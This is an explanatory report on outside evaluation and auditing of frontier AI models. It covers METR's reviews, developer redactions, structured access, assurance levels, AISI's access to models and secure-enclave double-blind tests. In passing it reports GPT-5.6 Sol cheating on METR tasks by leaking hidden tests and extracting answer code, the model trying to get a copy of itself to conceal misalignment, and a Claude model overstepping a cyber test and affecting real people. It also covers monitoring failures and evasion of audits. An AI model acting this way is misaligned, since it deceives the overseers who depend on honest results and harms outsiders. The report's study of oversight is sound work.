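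Some invented numbers may help show how the withheld examples could matter without changing METR's overall conclusion. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of attempting something catastrophic, a 5% chance of being able to succeed if nobody stops it, and, judging by the public evidence, a 10% chance of getting past monitoring. Multiplying the three gives a risk of 1 in 10,000. If the withheld examples raise the chance of getting past monitoring to 50%, the risk becomes 1 in 2,000, which is five times as high but still small.

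If a later model had a 50% chance of having the ability, the public evidence would suggest a risk of 1 in 1,000, and the full evidence 1 in 200. Weak monitoring matters more as models become more capable, so a reader who misjudged the monitoring in 2026 might not notice the mistake until it was much more serious.

Anthropic may have had a good reason to keep the examples private, since a detailed account of a monitoring failure might help a person, or a model trained on the public text, avoid detection. But this justifies withholding the details, not the fact that monitoring was weaker than it looked. METR was able to publish that fact without the examples, so readers know the direction of the error, which is perhaps the most useful part of the information. They still don't know how large the error was and can't judge whether METR read too much into a few bad cases.

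The public version disclosed several embarrassing facts, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *Anthropic Risk Report*. In one instance, agents ran unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources. But Mowshowitz's approval of the report depends on presuming that Anthropic did not leave out anything worse without saying so. A report can admit many problems and still mislead readers about them.

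Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic made no redactions to their review. But the public could not see everything METR had relied on, because Anthropic had already removed the examples from its own report, and METR conveyed their effect in its review without reproducing them. Outsiders therefore need to know about redactions to both documents.

The public lost more to Anthropic's heavy redactions in METR's November assessment of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also explained that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. Withholding ambiguous evidence is especially harmful because other experts might reach a different conclusion if they could see it. If a number had only one sensible reading,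 the public could rely on a trustworthy reviewer to report it.

Preparing raw material for an outside reviewer can also help a developer find problems it missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, and disclosed three in July. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude look more closely at the 9.2 million that this scan flagged. The company found no other cases as serious.

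Someone reviewing the method might have objected that Anthropic's first search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts. But the objection would have been theoretical until somebody collected the transcripts and found more than the agent had.

### Payment and control over the text

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on what they find. METR's *Evaluation reports* states that METR accepts no compensation for the model evaluations listed there, many of which were done in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. The list doesn't include the gpt-oss review or the misalignment review, so it's unclear from this statement whether METR was compensated for them.

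The companies had more obvious influence through their rights over publication:

| METR's work | What the developer could do | What changed before publication |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss review, October 2025 | Approve or refuse the text, under a nondisclosure agreement | METR removed a comparison with an earlier draft |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Redact any part or block the whole review | Minor changes, no redactions, same conclusions |
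| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any nonpublic information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

OpenAI has published sample clauses from its contracts with outside testers. The clauses make the outputs of unreleased models confidential, along with anything the tester creates by using those models. They also require written approval before publication, so a tester who found something alarming in an unreleased model could not announce it without that approval. In one of the agreements, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but the model would probably be obsolete by then.

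Anthropic let METR publish a critical review, which is to its credit. But when developers have the right to block reviews, the public sees only the ones they allow and might never know that a blocked review existed. Unpublished drug trials create the same problem.

The terms of the November assessment partly address this. METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR made a similar statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It said that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers who compare the two statements can see that they should be much more cautious about the November evidence. Grossman and Dye's reasoning also implies that a company gains less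 from hiding a bad result when everyone knows it is hiding something.

Some critics think METR is too close to the companies for its reviews to help much. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not a meaningful check. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority it gives METR.

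The October review used the phrase "far from adequate", which is some evidence against the suspicion that METR goes easy on its friends. But although METR could criticise the report, it had no authority to make Anthropic improve its monitoring, show the examples to a regulator or delay a model. Social ties would also matter most in judgments that outsiders can't check, such as how much weight to give ambiguous redacted evidence.

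### Changes across the Anthropic reviews

METR's access to Anthropic has varied between reviews. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company's first report of this kind, as practice for possible future obligations. They published it alongside an internal review by two colleagues and a review by METR, which could question staff in interviews and in writing. When METR (2026) reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it read five passages left out of the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues had only the internal report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". METR had much wider access for the November assessment.

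The earlier reviews also led to revisions. Anthropic sent METR a changed version of the Opus 4.6 report, and METR reviewed both versions. For a February report on automated research, METR published its original review and an update that anticipated Anthropic's changes. In the update, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR reached the same unfavourable verdict.

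For both of these, METR included an appendix explaining how its two versions differed. OpenAI had asked METR to remove this sort of comparison from the gpt-oss review. Such a comparison is particularly useful when a developer revises its argument after criticism, because the new version may contain better evidence or merely more careful wording.

Anthropic's comments on a draft of the October review led METR to make minor changes, but the company does not appear to have published any other reply. Before the review came out, Anthropic announced that it would give independent evaluators more access. METR had already agreed to do the work by then, so Jurkovic and colleagues did not get the wider access, but they expected later reviews to have different terms.

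## Structured access for outside testers

When METR reviewed OpenAI's methods and Anthropic's risk evidence, it relied on results the companies had produced. An outsider can also run new tests without holding a copy of the model. In this arrangement, called structured access, the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and lets the tester use the model through a controlled connection.

Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager examined what outside researchers need from developers in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), and recommended that developers build special research interfaces. Stephen Casper and colleagues went further in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), arguing that testers with black-box access, who can only send queries and read the answers, will miss serious problems. White-box access lets testers inspect a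 model's internal workings and retrain it, while grey-box access gives a partial view of those workings. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see company documents. Bucknall, Trager and Casper later worked with Brundage and colleagues on *Frontier AI Auditing*, which develops these ideas into a plan for audits.

Testing has become harder since those first two papers. At that time, most tests asked a chatbot a question and graded the reply. Models now work through long tasks with software tools, so their scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps track of its work. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5.5, which did better in simulated cyberattacks when the harness preserved the important parts of its earlier work. A tester with a cruder harness would have underestimated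 the model, however good the tester's access. Outside testers therefore also need the developer's advice on how to get a model to perform at its best.

### What each kind of access reveals

The invented virus test shows what outsiders could learn from five kinds of access:

| Access | What a tester of the virus model could learn |
|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Whether the released model helps with virus work, and whether clever prompts get around its refusals |
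| A version without safeguards | How well the model does on the questions it had refused to answer |
| Visible reasoning | Whether the model recognised the test or seemed to hold back |
| Retraining through an interface | Whether practice on similar laboratory problems lifts the score above 60% |
| Company documents and staff | How often the developer ran its own test, and whether it has more dangerous models elsewhere |

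Testers can attack a model's safeguards using only ordinary queries. When experts at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-5.5, they found a single attack pattern that got forbidden hacking help across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. But failing to find a dangerous ability is weaker evidence than finding one. In another AISI exercise that OpenAI describes, raising the amount of text a model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) improved its performance by up to 59%. Performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, so even the result at that level was only a lower limit on the model's ability.

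A version without safeguards lets the tester measure a model's ability without refusals getting in the way. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that, with their cyber safeguards switched off by the institute, both models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. This is good evidence of what the models can do, but the public uses versions with the safeguards on, so a tester needs both versions to judge a release.

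Reading a model's reasoning can change how testers interpret a good result. Apollo Research, a safety testing organisation, gave GPT-5.5 reason to believe that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly, so there was little sign that it was hiding its abilities. But its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of these samples, and in none of the comparison samples. A tester who saw only the answers would have been too confident in the result. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to reasoning since GPT-5.

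Retraining lets a tester imitate an attacker who has stolen the weights, or bring out abilities that prompting alone doesn't. If the developer provides an interface and the computing power, the tester doesn't need a large data centre. The tester still needs retraining skills, which OpenAI considered scarce when it planned the gpt-oss review.

Company documents can show whether the tester examined the right model. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer may have research models, previews for partners, versions customised for clients and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A tester could correctly find that the main product is well controlled but miss a riskier system used by the developer's own staff.

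### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with four of these five kinds of access. OpenAI gave METR remote access to the finished model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI supplied a guide to its Codex harness, along with updated answers to a questionnaire about its practices. OpenAI did not list any way for METR to retrain the model.

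METR planned to measure the model's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds where the success rate drops to 50%.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

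The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None given; too long for these tasks to measure reliably |

How a tester counts cheating can greatly affect a model's estimated time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 50 hours. It solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the tester discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The estimated time horizon would likely be below 50 hours in the first two cases and above 50 hours in the third.

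None of the three treatments is clearly right. A model that cheats may be unable to solve the task, or it may be able to and take the shortcut anyway. Discarding the attempts avoids guessing which, but it left METR without data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The top of the resulting range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

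An overseer who reviewed the method beforehand would probably have approved it. METR had an established set of tasks and a rule for cheating, and the rule had worked for an earlier model. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when METR accounted for cheating. But for GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest estimate was at least 24 times the lowest. A careful reviewer might have asked what would happen if a model cheated constantly, but only the results could show that one did and that the method had stopped working.

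After its own measurement failed, METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. This was a sensible use of the available evidence, but relying partly on the developer's own results made the risk assessment less independent than the test METR had planned.

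OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such open misbehaviour, because this suggested the company would probably catch something worse. But METR would worry if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. By this reasoning, good behaviour in a test would do almost nothing to reassure METR about a future model. METR says that telling good behaviour from successful concealment requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which ordinary testing before release does not provide.

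METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text. Both sides informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone in response to the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on nonpublic information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

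OpenAI had no such control over the parts of the evaluation that used only information that had since become public. A developer's veto therefore matters most for findings from deeper access, such as the internal incidents, which nobody else can check.

### How much an audit can establish

Readers need a way to tell a three-week test from a thorough investigation. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. A high level doesn't mean a company is safe, since an auditor could be very confident that its safeguards are poor.

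| Level | Typical access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Queries to several versions for weeks or a few months, visible reasoning, removable safeguards, some company information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; obvious safeguard failures | Abilities that need expert elicitation; undisclosed models; deliberate concealment |
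| 2: Moderate | Several months with a partial view of model internals, samples of logs, decision records and staff interviews | Carelessness; cherry-picked results; differences between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: High | Several years with full access to all models and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
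| 4: Very high | Continuous access for several independent teams, with surprise inspections and checks on hardware | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs and selective disclosure | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol looks most like Level 1. An auditor at that level could test a version of the virus model that has no safeguards on new virus questions. If the model answered badly, the auditor could say that a few weeks of testing had found no evidence of a dangerous ability. The auditor would still have to trust much of what the developer said about everything else.

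At Level 2, the auditor could rerun the developer's 200 questions, notice the refusals, and check whether staff had followed the release rule. The auditor would also check that the tested model was the one the developer had released. Level 2 is the lowest level at which Brundage and colleagues expect an audit to detect cherry-picking. But the auditor would still assume that the samples were representative and that the company wasn't actively lying, so a developer that had hidden nine of its ten test runs might go undetected.

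Levels 3 and 4 do not depend on most of that trust. At Level 3, someone other than the audited company must pay the auditor, and an oversight body receives the unredacted reports. Level 4 is meant to be strong enough to verify an agreement between rival countries, so governments would probably have to take part.

Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as the minimum for advanced AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought Level 2 would be ready by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in it. They considered Level 3 very difficult at best and Level 4 infeasible at the time, though both might become possible during 2027.

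They estimate, with great uncertainty, that a Level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a Level 2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million would spend about 0.2% of it on a $1 million audit, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to Level 2. Finding qualified auditors and protecting secrets may be harder.

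The proposal also includes a useful rule that if a company refuses access without an adequate reason, auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors already do. Grossman's buyer drew the same conclusion from an unlabelled box. Auditors are better placed than the public to draw it because they know what the company declined to provide and can ask why.

### Security and time

Giving testers a model without safeguards creates its own danger. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were turned off. In 9 of the 43 runs, it went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, which was then its standard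 practice for cyber tests but no longer is.

Developers have had similar accidents in their own tests, so accidents by outside testers are a poor argument for leaving all testing to developers. But every outside tester needs an environment as secure as the developer's, since an accident at either could harm people not involved in the testing.

To prevent leaks of company secrets, Brundage and colleagues suggest having auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices, under contracts that make them liable for leaks. They also want to keep the test questions secret by preventing the company from watching the tests. These precautions conflict because the company wants to watch auditors who want privacy. Hardware that protects both the model weights and the questions might help.

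A short testing period makes outside testers' findings less reliable, and those findings may soon be out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its software. They propose that each certificate state which model and safeguards it covers, and that it expire or go under review when something important changes. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger expiry or review.

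### AISI's access without legal powers

AISI depends on developers' cooperation. It had tested more than 30 models by April, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament by the junior technology minister Kanishka Narayan (2026). Narayan told Parliament in July that legislation might eventually be part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, but Britain had not made testing before release compulsory.

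Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that in September Anthropic left AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time. Anthropic announced that only some American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and that this was its policy "because they're American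 companies".

The security argument has some merit. If a new model can find unknown flaws in American networks, officials may want time to fix them before more people have access to it. But AISI is a government body in an allied country and could help find the flaws. The official's other reason is mostly about which government goes first. If access is delayed, AISI could also lose its chance to influence a release.

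The dispute was short. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI published its Zero Energy results on December 1. It had tested OpenAI's models with their safeguards off, which suggests that it again had special access, though not necessarily before the models' release.

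By then, a House of Commons committee had called for a stronger basis for AISI's access to models. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praised AISI's work but identified ten gaps in Britain's rules, including the lack of any legal power to obtain models. It warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or learn about incidents.

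A legal right of access would help if a developer refused to cooperate, but it would be less effective against pressure from the US government. The committee notes that most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model there, but a company with conflicting orders from two governments might delay its British launch instead.

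Access alone would also not be enough. The committee found that nothing guarantees action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety, and that Britain lacks the power to restrict or halt a release. If AISI ran the virus test and got 65%, it could warn the developer and ministers, but neither AISI nor the ministers could order the developer to add safeguards.

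## Evaluations inside secure hardware

If an outside tester and a developer run an evaluation inside a secure enclave, they can keep the test questions and the model secret from each other, and only the results come out. Without the enclave, either the tester sends the questions to the developer's computers and has to trust the developer not to keep them, or the developer sends the tester a copy of the model and has to trust the tester not to leak it.

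Until recently, testers mostly relied on contracts and on the developer's promise not to log their questions. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, doubt that this is enough. They cite Xu and colleagues, who examined 31 models in 2024 and found strong evidence that benchmark questions had leaked into the training of about half of them.

### How two parties share one machine

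Computers commonly encrypt files on disk and data sent over the internet, but they decrypt the data in memory to work on it, and whoever runs the machine can read it there. Confidential computing encrypts the memory as well. The chip creates a temporary key when the enclave starts, encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys the key when the enclave stops. The cloud company that owns the machine can't read the key.

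Encryption alone would not protect the questions, because a program inside the enclave could copy them and send them out. Both sides therefore need to know exactly which program is running. Attestation tells them, in five steps:

1. The manufacturer builds a unique secret number into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone recognise the chip's signature.
2. As the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of its software. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing a single character of the file changes the hash.
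3. The chip signs a report that contains the hashes and a new public key. Only the enclave holds the matching private key.
4. Each party sends the enclave a random number to include in the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The party then checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the program it agreed to.
5. If everything matches, each party encrypts its secret so that only the enclave can decrypt it, and uploads it.

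To make the comparison in the fourth step, the parties must know which hashes to expect. The simplest solution is to publish the program's source code and make sure that building it always produces an identical file. Anyone can then rebuild the program and calculate the hashes.

This is harder when the code is also secret. A developer may not want to reveal how it runs its model, and a tester may not want to reveal how it grades the answers. Trask and colleagues suggest that each side show its code with parts blacked out. Software would then confirm that the blacked-out parts use only operations from an agreed list, such as adding arrays of numbers, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

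### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a complete procedure for testing a model this way and letting its users check the result. Suppose the 200 questions in the invented virus test belong to an independent auditor, who has agreed on them with a regulator. The audit would work like this:

1. Preparation. If the model is too big for the enclave, the developer compresses it by storing each weight less precisely. This also happens in an enclave, which produces a signed statement that the small model came from the large one.
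2. Loading. The auditor uploads the encrypted questions and grading code, and the developer uploads the encrypted model.
3. Measuring. The enclave computes hashes of the model, the code and the questions.
4. Running. The auditor's code puts the questions to the model in a walled-off part of the enclave, where neither side's software can tamper with the enclave itself. It outputs a single score.
5. Signing. The chip signs a statement that ties the score to the three hashes.
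6. Publishing. The enclave adds the statement to a public log.
7. Checking. When the developer later offers the model to users, it runs the model in an enclave that compares the model's hash with the log and stops if they differ. Each user gets a signed statement linking the answer, the model and the score.

The last step would have helped with Chatbot Arena, where nothing guaranteed that the model on the leaderboard was the one the public could use. The step requires developers to serve their users from enclaves, which is becoming more realistic. In June, Google Cloud (2026) announced that it had worked with Apple to run Apple's confidential computing service on Google's machines.

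Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPUs, the chips that normally run large models. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and compressed it to four bits per weight. They then ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic content. For comparison, they ran the same tests without an enclave:

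| Setup | Knowledge questions right | Toxic outputs | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | 51.4% | 2.4% | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Same number of processor cores, no enclave | 52.6% | 2.0% | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Machine at the same price, no enclave | 48.6% | 1.7% | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| GPU with a less compressed model, no enclave | 58.9% | 2.6% | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave itself made little difference to the scores. The model scored 7.5 points higher on the GPU, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to the less compressed weights and a longer context (the amount of text the model can consider at once). A gap that size could change the outcome of an audit. If compression lowered the virus model's score by 7.5 points, from 59.5% to 52%, the signed statement that one model came from the other would still be correct.

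The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same number of cores without one and, by the prices in the table, about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give the second figure as 21.7, but that is the ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave.

For a small model, slowness is a bigger problem than cost. If each of the virus test's 1,000 answers were 500 tokens long, the enclave would take a little over three days and cost $29, compared with 41 minutes and 60 cents on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected that enclaves on GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times, and later measurements have found much lower overhead than that.

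### From GPT-2 to Gemini

Two organisations first tried an enclave evaluation on a GPU in 2024, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes the privacy software PySyft, ran the pilot with staff from Anthropic and Britain's AISI. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old and very small public model, as a stand-in for its own models, and AISI supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset.

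Each side first published a fake version of its asset, so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the real assets. Both sides then reviewed and approved all the code, and the enclave sent the result only to the researcher who had started the run. The whole process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds of that.

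The pilot left several problems unsolved. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, which a developer would want to hide. Nobody had tried the method on a cluster of GPUs, where the timing of messages between chips might leak information about the model. Participants also wanted a simpler way to confirm that everything was secure, like the lock icon in a web browser. Because both assets were public, neither organisation had put a real secret in the enclave. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that doing so was the central goal and that the 2024 pilot did not reach it.

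In August 2026, Google DeepMind loaded Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models, into an enclave with a single GPU, as Isaac, Messing and Lum describe in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. AVERI, an American research institute that works on AI auditing, tested the model with questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The questions came from a reserve set that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own secret prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

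The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers. AVERI decrypted and graded the answers itself, so its staff could read the transcripts, unlike the auditor in the Attestable Audits design. The joint technical report describes the procedure without giving scores, so it is evidence that the method works but not that the model is safe.

The evaluators also got a weaker guarantee than the design calls for. The team could not replace all of Google's code for running the model with open components, so AVERI had to accept some code that only Google could inspect. Google's own service signed and verified the attestation report, and outsiders could not independently rebuild the enclave's operating system. An enclave is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude. Here the cloud company also owned the model,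 so the evaluators were relying partly on the company they were testing. They were still much better protected than if they had sent their questions through Google's ordinary interface.

### Speed and size

Trask and colleagues did not measure how much the enclave slowed the model, and cite a figure of less than 5% that NVIDIA published in 2023. Independent measurements vary more:

| Measurement | Hardware | Loss of speed |
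|---|---|---|
| Chrapek, 2025 | H100 GPU | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | One H100 GPU | About 15% and 17.5% for two models |
| Asad and Grunseid, 2026 | Up to eight B200 GPUs | 1–3% with well-adjusted software; 30–40% with standard software |

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, 2025) found that the loss shrank as the GPU processed more requests at once and as the inputs got longer. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) used the same type of Google machine as the August pilot, so its results may be the best guide to the pilot's speed. It reports larger losses, of 17.7% and 21.1%, because it calculates them relative to the slower run. Users also waited 22% to 28% longer for the first word of an answer.

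The newest results are in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). Confidential mode hardly slowed the GPU's calculations, but it did slow the encrypted communication around them. Sending one command to the GPU took about 16 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 3.5 normally. In a simulated model that needed 181 commands per step, each step took 2.4 times as long. When the software bundled the commands into one, the slowdown fell to 4%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, but they compared the two modes on the same machine and published their settings.

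These losses are small enough for most evaluations. A ten-hour test would take less than 12 hours with a 15% loss of speed, and less than 17 hours with a 40% loss.

Size is now the bigger technical obstacle. The largest model that Asad and Grunseid tested had 397 billion parameters and ran on one machine with eight GPUs and about 1.5 terabytes of total usable GPU memory. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, notes that the weights of the most powerful models take up several terabytes and that current enclaves are usually unsuitable for them. Such a model would need several machines with encrypted links between them, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much those links would slow it down. Trask and colleagues plan to try larger clusters next.

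Legal agreements and code review now seem to take more effort than the computing. If developers and testers could agree on standard software, they might avoid repeating much of this work for each test. The American standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides, and intends to use the findings in voluntary standards.

### Secret questions and a published score

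Attestable Audits reverses method-only oversight, because the public learns the score but can't read the questions.

| Who | Weights | Questions | Transcripts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method-only overseer | No | Yes | No | No |
| Attestable Audits: auditor | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attestable Audits: developer | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Attestable Audits: public | No | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini pilot: AVERI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
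| Gemini pilot: Google | Yes | No | No | Not specified |

Enclaves address most of the legitimate reasons for secrecy. The developer's weights and the tester's questions stay secret, and if dangerous transcripts never leave the enclave, nobody can steal them from the auditor's files. A government could even test a model with classified questions.

Enclaves do not solve the problem of legal liability. If the virus model scored 65%, the signed score in a public log would be better evidence for a court than a number in an internal memo. Publishing it would also discourage testing, as exposure does in the economic models. A developer that fears a bad result can refuse to load its model, and the hardware can't prevent that. An overseer would still need a law that requires the test, or a safe harbour that makes taking part less risky.

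Enclaves partly solve the problem of scores revealing commercial progress. The code running in the enclave could report only whether a model scored above or below 60%, so rivals would not learn how far its abilities had advanced. But an overseer could not tell a model at 30% from one at 59%, and the model at 59% may need another test much sooner.

The parties can also program the enclave to send the result to only one of them. A developer could therefore get a trustworthy score that it never shows anyone. The agreement between the parties, not the chip, determines whether an overseer sees the score.

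### What testers give up

Attestation proves which code ran, but not that the code was a good test. If the auditor's grader counted the virus model's refusals as wrong answers, the enclave would sign the misleading 52%, and every part of the signed statement would be true. A reader might trust the number more because of the signature.

The auditor could prevent this by having the code report 520 right answers, 280 wrong ones and 200 refusals. But the auditor would have to anticipate refusals, and testers often discover such problems only by reading what the model did. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, its estimate of the model's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated cheating. An enclave that released one number under METR's standard rule would have reported about 11 hours, with no sign that the model had cheated.

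Improving a test is also harder inside an enclave. Testers who want to bring out a model's full ability normally try a prompt, see how it fails and try again. In an enclave, both parties may have to approve each new version of the code. At the pace of the 2024 pilot, 50 rounds of changes would take about 23 hours of joint calls. Approving a small edit should be quicker, and the parties could agree in advance to let the tester change the prompts freely. But the more freedom the tester has, the more the developer may worry that someone will use queries to extract information about the model. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge this risk when the public uses a model, and their design doesn't remove it.

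Giving the transcripts to the tester, as in the Gemini pilot, solves much of this. But the tester must then protect any dangerous material in them, and the developer must accept that an outsider holds many examples of its model's output. For a test about viruses, the parties could compromise by letting the tester read transcripts on a secure machine without taking copies.

In return for these restrictions, an overseer is much better protected against developers who repeat a test until they pass. The developer can't rehearse on questions it has never seen, and each completed run adds a score to the public log. A developer that ran the virus test ten times would leave ten scores in the log, so it could not present the lowest as its only result. The questions also stay secret after the test, so the auditor can reuse them on the next model and compare the two models fairly.

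### Trusting the chip maker

With an enclave, the tester and the developer don't have to trust each other, but both have to trust the company that made the chip. If the manufacturer mishandled the keys it uses to vouch for its chips, someone could make a fake enclave look genuine. The lowest layers of a chip's software are also closed source, so outsiders can't rebuild them to check the hashes. Researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves, and current enclaves offer limited protection against a skilled attacker who can physically reach the machine. Running the test in a building that neither the developer nor the tester controls would therefore be safer.

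Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on chips from several manufacturers, so that readers can rely on whichever they trust. This makes the score more reliable but increases the risk of leaking the model's weights or the test questions. Suppose there are three types of chip, and each has an independent 2% chance of a serious flaw. Somebody could forge all three results only if all three types were flawed, and the chance of that is 8 in a million. But the chance that at least one is flawed and could leak the weights or questions is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%. A developer with valuable weights would probably prefer to use a single type of chip, or a cryptographic proof that needs no trusted chip at all.

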